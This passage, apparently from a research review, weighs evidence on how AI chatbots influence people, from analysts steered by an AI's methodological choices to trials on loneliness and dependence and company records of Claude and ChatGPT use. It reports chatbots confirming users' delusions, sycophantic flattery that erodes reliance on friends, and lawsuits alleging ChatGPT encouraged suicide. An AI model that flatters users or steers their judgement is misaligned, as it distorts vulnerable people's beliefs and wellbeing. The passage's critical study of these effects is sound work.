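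Another 11 analysts worked without AI. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), they had chosen to do so. A second Ifeng article, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports serious errors in 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with AI. They also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65. The comparison suggests that relying on the AI had benefits as well as risks, but it cannot isolate the AI's effect on analysts' judgement, because people who turn down an AI may differ from those who accept one, and 55% of 11 is only six people.

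It is also unclear how many minds the AI changed. KIberblick, a German website about AI, reports in its article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that on 77% of the choices, the AI gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts may have had no opinion to change. Those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

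### How little the null result excludes

Ifeng reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the AI's influence. However, 50 people are too few to show that expertise gives no protection.

The 50 analysts made 200 of the four methodological choices between them. Suppose researchers divide the analysts into a more experienced and a less experienced half, and treat every choice as independent. Each half then has 100 choices. With 86% of choices following the AI, the standard error of the difference between the halves is

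√(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points.

For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be 2.8 times its standard error, or about 14 points. If the less experienced half of the analysts followed the AI 90% of the time and the more experienced half 82%, the experiment would probably miss the difference. The gap between opposed AIs would then be 80 points in the less experienced half and 64 in the more experienced half, so the AI's influence would be a fifth smaller among the more experienced. If some analysts follow the AI more consistently than others, the choices are not independent, and the difference would have to be even larger to be detected.

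Self-rated expertise is harder to test because 90% of the analysts called themselves proficient or expert, which leaves about five who did not. If those five had followed the AI on all 20 of their choices, the other 45 would have followed it on 152 of their 180, or 84%. Even that difference would not have been significant (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08).

The experiment also included no novices, so it shows that experts can be steered but not whether they are steered as easily as other people. An older study, described by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, made that comparison by giving estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups' judgements equally, which the students admitted but most of the agents denied.

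Wright (2026) notes in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that the analysts were experts in statistics but not in farming. Someone who knew the cooperative's business might have had firmer views on which measure of productivity mattered. Both options were defensible, so the analysts had no statistical reason to reject the one the AI preferred.

Expertise may help more when an AI's work can be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with different levels of data-science skill used the same AI agent to take a test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts completed less but more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. The sample is tiny, but the result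 fits with Anthropic's. Experts may be better at catching an AI's mistakes and still accept its preference when it hasn't made any.

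## Month-long trials and records of real use

Most persuasion experiments give each person one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so they tell researchers little about someone who confides in the same chatbot every evening. People in a crisis also rarely take part. Evidence about lonely, attached and distressed people comes from trials that last several weeks and from companies' records of how people use their chatbots. The trials mostly measure attachment and wellbeing, so they can show whether some people come to depend on a chatbot more than others, but not whether those people are easier to persuade.

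### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and told them to discuss personal questions, impersonal ones or anything they liked. This allows fair comparisons between versions of the chatbot, but everyone used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how four weeks of use compares with none. On average, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

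People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than others who had started at the same level. But participants chose how long to chat, so these differences don't establish that chatting caused the loneliness. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup.

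Because participants chose how long to chat, comparisons between versions are also harder to interpret. For a given amount of daily use, people with the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the version affected how long people chatted, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, while six minutes was typical with the expressive voice. If keen users are more dependent for other reasons, comparing people with equal use makes text look worse than it is.

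Some characteristics predicted worse outcomes. Participants who tend to become strongly attached to others, or who avoid their own emotions, ended the month lonelier than others who started out equally lonely. Those who had already used companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, became more dependent. These exploratory results do not show that the chatbot affected these groups more, because they might have become lonelier even without it. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but the researchers measured trust only at the end, as in the DeepMind manipulation experiments.

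Researchers have to compare the randomised versions of a chatbot within groups to find out whom each version affects most. Fang and colleagues did this using participants' first scores on each outcome. Compared with open-ended chats, personal conversations reduced socialising more among people who already socialised little (p = 0.02). But with four comparisons for each of four outcomes, there is about a 28% chance of at least one p-value that low even if no real differences exist. The expressive voice seemed to reduce dependence most among people whose first dependence score was high, but that score came after a week of use, when the voice could already have affected it. The researchers highlight no interactions involving initial loneliness.

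### Friendly and tool-like chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They shifted its behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. At high settings the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the person, while at low settings it was formal and impersonal. The researchers randomised this setting, whether people discussed their personal lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

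On scales from 0 to 100, the friend-like versions made people 6.0 points sadder than the tool-like ones did when the week's conversations ended, and 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. People initially rated the friend-like versions 11 points more engaging than the tool-like ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session.

Wellbeing hardly differed between the two kinds of chatbot. The gap was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health, which includes loneliness (−0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy.

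The published models adjust for initial wellbeing but include no interaction between the chatbot's friendliness and initial loneliness. Judging by the confidence intervals, a test for this interaction on the trial's data would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations in emotional health, or 0.29 in social health, between the effect on the loneliest tenth and the effect on everyone else.

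Kirk and colleagues looked at individual trajectories and found that for 23% of participants, liking for the chatbot fell over the month while sadness at parting from it rose, which they describe as a signal of dependency. That figure is not a count of dependent people, because the main classification considers only the direction of each change, so tiny changes count as much as large ones. Sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of participants would show both (0.68 × 0.41), so the combination was less common than would be expected by chance.

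The randomised comparison is more informative. Friend-like versions led to one additional person showing this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of a tool-like version. Together with the published odds ratio, this implies that about 21% of people showed the pattern with tool-like versions and 25% with friend-like ones. Friend-like chatbots that discussed people's personal lives led to one additional case for every 11 people, compared with tool-like chatbots that discussed policy. As with the petitions, these are net figures, so larger changes in opposite directions could have partly cancelled out.

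The trial also collected persuasion data, which the researchers are keeping for a separate paper. Participants discussed moral dilemmas and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. In the policy conversations, the AI argued for a proposal, and people rated their support before and after. About 1,000 people were assigned to these conversations and could have up to 20 each, so the researchers could check whether the same people move further every time. These participants had no neutral chats for comparison, so some apparent susceptibility could be a habit of giving higher answers after any conversation. Even so, the researchers could test whether lonely people, or people who grew attached, moved further than others.

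### Flattery, isolation and memory

The most direct test of whether AI affects isolated people differently is a trial of sycophantic AI, which affirms whatever the user thinks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

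People usually preferred to ask friends and family for advice. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one reduced this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). It also lowered people's satisfaction with their real social contacts from 5.70 to 5.51, although they spent as much time with others.

The researchers preregistered tests of whether these effects depended on the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness or their prior trust in AI advice. None of the three changed the effect on any of the four main outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, and that sycophancy can affect even the median user.

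This is evidence against very large differences between subgroups, but substantial ones could still exist. If the four conditions were equal in size, the comparison between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots included about 680 people. Suppose the effect on advice-seeking was zero among people with social networks one standard deviation stronger than average, 0.19 at the average, and 0.38 among people with networks one standard deviation weaker. The trial would miss that pattern about three times in ten, and more often if the measure of social networks was unreliable. The other three main outcomes showed no significant average effect, and social satisfaction, which fell, was not one of the four main outcomes. Finding no moderators also doesn't show that the median person was affected, because a strongly affected minority could be spread evenly across subgroups.

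The result for trust also differs from Costello and colleagues' finding that people who trusted AI changed their beliefs about conspiracies more. The two results may be compatible, because trust may help an AI persuade people about facts without making them more likely to prefer it to their friends.

Two trials tested the effect of a chatbot remembering its user. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Depending on the condition, the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, had a summary of the person's survey answers, or had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was changed mainly because of repeated use, not because of what it knew about them. Kirk and colleagues also found mostly null effects of memory over four weeks.

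Precautions also make such trials safer than ordinary use. In a pilot, the DeepMind researchers saw the model intensify the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions to prevent this. The change protected participants but removed from the trial a behaviour that might matter most for distressed people.

### Taking the chatbot away

Researchers can also avoid relying on how many hours people choose to use AI by paying regular users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day did (p = 0.028), and people reported more in-person contact with others. Some said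 they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

The benefit was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer (p = 0.021). If the published coefficient is per standard deviation, loneliness fell by about 0.21 among people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average, and hardly at all among people whose accounts were one standard deviation newer. Long-time users may differ from newcomers in other ways, so the length of use may not be the cause.

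Zhao and colleagues found no detectable link between how many minutes a day people used AI and how much they benefited from stopping (p = 0.97). If long hours had caused the loneliness of heavy users in Fang and colleagues' trial, heavy users might be expected to gain most from stopping. This result is a reason to doubt that explanation, though Zhao and colleagues studied a different group and could have missed a modest difference.

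Their recruitment also excluded some of the people of most concern, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which anyone strongly attached to a chatbot might refuse. Dropout was uneven too, with 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group completing the final survey of the intervention period. The estimates remained similar after the researchers adjusted for this statistically.

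Surveys of companion users reach people who are more attached to their chatbots, but they lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and followed up 439 of them roughly a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But unhappy people may also be more likely to keep a chatbot companion, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take part in the follow-up.

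### A week of conversations with Claude

Company records include people who would never join a trial. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They used other copies of Claude to rate each conversation's "disempowerment potential", which is its potential to leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values.

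About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as being in an acute crisis. 0.048% showed signs that a distorted belief had taken hold, for instance because the user had acted on it. Sharma and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound, since people who come to harm may never return to tell the chatbot.

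The most common mechanism was Claude agreeing with users. Users often arrived with a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it and built on each confirmation. Some came to describe elaborate plots against them by relatives, colleagues or government agencies. In most persuasion experiments, by contrast, researchers choose a position and the AI argues for it. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments left out firm believers, so they could not test this kind of agreement.

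Signs of harm were more common when users seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude, or dependent on it, or when they treated it as an authority. Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, attachment and deference to authority were most strongly linked to signs of actual harm. This fits the idea that attached people are more susceptible, but the same model rated both the user's state and the harm using the same text, so a message about being followed by spies could raise both ratings. Someone with delusions may also seek out a chatbot and act on false beliefs regardless of its replies.

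More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this makes the ratings of severe cases look more certain than they are. The scale has only four levels, so a moderate case that Claude rated as severe would still count as a match.

These rates also count conversations, not people. If a million people each have ten conversations in a week and 0.076% of those conversations are severe, the 7,600 severe conversations could come from 7,600 people who had one each or from 760 people who had ten each. Emotional use of ChatGPT does seem to be concentrated. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional signals.

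### Fifty-four people in 77,000

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people appear in more than one category. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users when it published these figures, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the number at 1.2 billion. The table assumes that the 2025 rates still hold and that each sample resembles ChatGPT's users.

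| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Among 1.2 billion users | In a sample of 77,000 | In a sample of 2,028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 54 | 1.4 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 115 | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 115 | 3 |

The last column corresponds to the size of Kirk and colleagues' trial. There would have been an even chance that none of Fang and colleagues' 981 participants had signs of psychosis or mania.

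The levers study is the largest of the persuasion experiments, with nearly 77,000 participants, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. Some people took part more than once, so the 54 expected cases would involve only about 30 people. Attention checks and the limits of survey panels would probably reduce that number further.

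Even if the AI moved 54 of the 77,000 participants 50 points further than everyone else, the average effect would rise by less than 0.04 points. The difference would be hard to detect even if the researchers knew exactly who the 54 were. If 5,000 participants were in the control group, about 50 of the 54 would have had a persuasive conversation and three or four a neutral one. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the AI would have to move the 54 about 31 points further than everyone else for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

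In practice, researchers would have to find these 54 people with a questionnaire. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of the other participants, it would pick out about 770 people without the condition along with the 54 who have it. Only one in fifteen people flagged would have the condition, so a 50-point difference would shrink to just over 3 points in the flagged group.

OpenAI acknowledges that its own detection has the same weakness. If 0.05% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system caught 80% of them but also flagged 0.03% of everyone else, it would flag 0.07% of users in total, the figure OpenAI published. More than two in five of the flagged users would be false alarms.

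A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure could range from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to about 3.6%, if different people do each week. None of these rates shows that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. OpenAI notes that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a service with a billion users will have many who were already ill.

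### Case reports and lawsuits

The most severe outcomes appear in case reports and court documents. Sharma and colleagues cite reports linking long AI conversations with delusional beliefs and later harm. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* describes a lawsuit in which an American family alleges that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life.

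Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* from Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

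These accounts show that severe cases are reported. A transcript can also show what a chatbot wrote and how the person responded over weeks or months, which a survey cannot. But lawsuits cannot be used to estimate how often harm occurs, because nobody counts the people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. A transcript alone also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Even if a chatbot prevented more deaths than it caused, the families of people it harmed could still sue, and the court records would not include the people it helped.

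OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. In October 2025 it said that work with more than 170 clinicians had reduced ChatGPT's undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable responses, although they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the area assessed. None of these figures measures how the responses affected users.

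OpenAI could learn more about those people by giving a safety update to a random half of users first and comparing how many in each group later show signs of a crisis. It would need about a million users in each group, less than 0.2% of its weekly users in total, to detect a fall from 0.07% to 0.06%. The update might also change what people tell the chatbot, so the company would need a measure of harm from outside the conversations.
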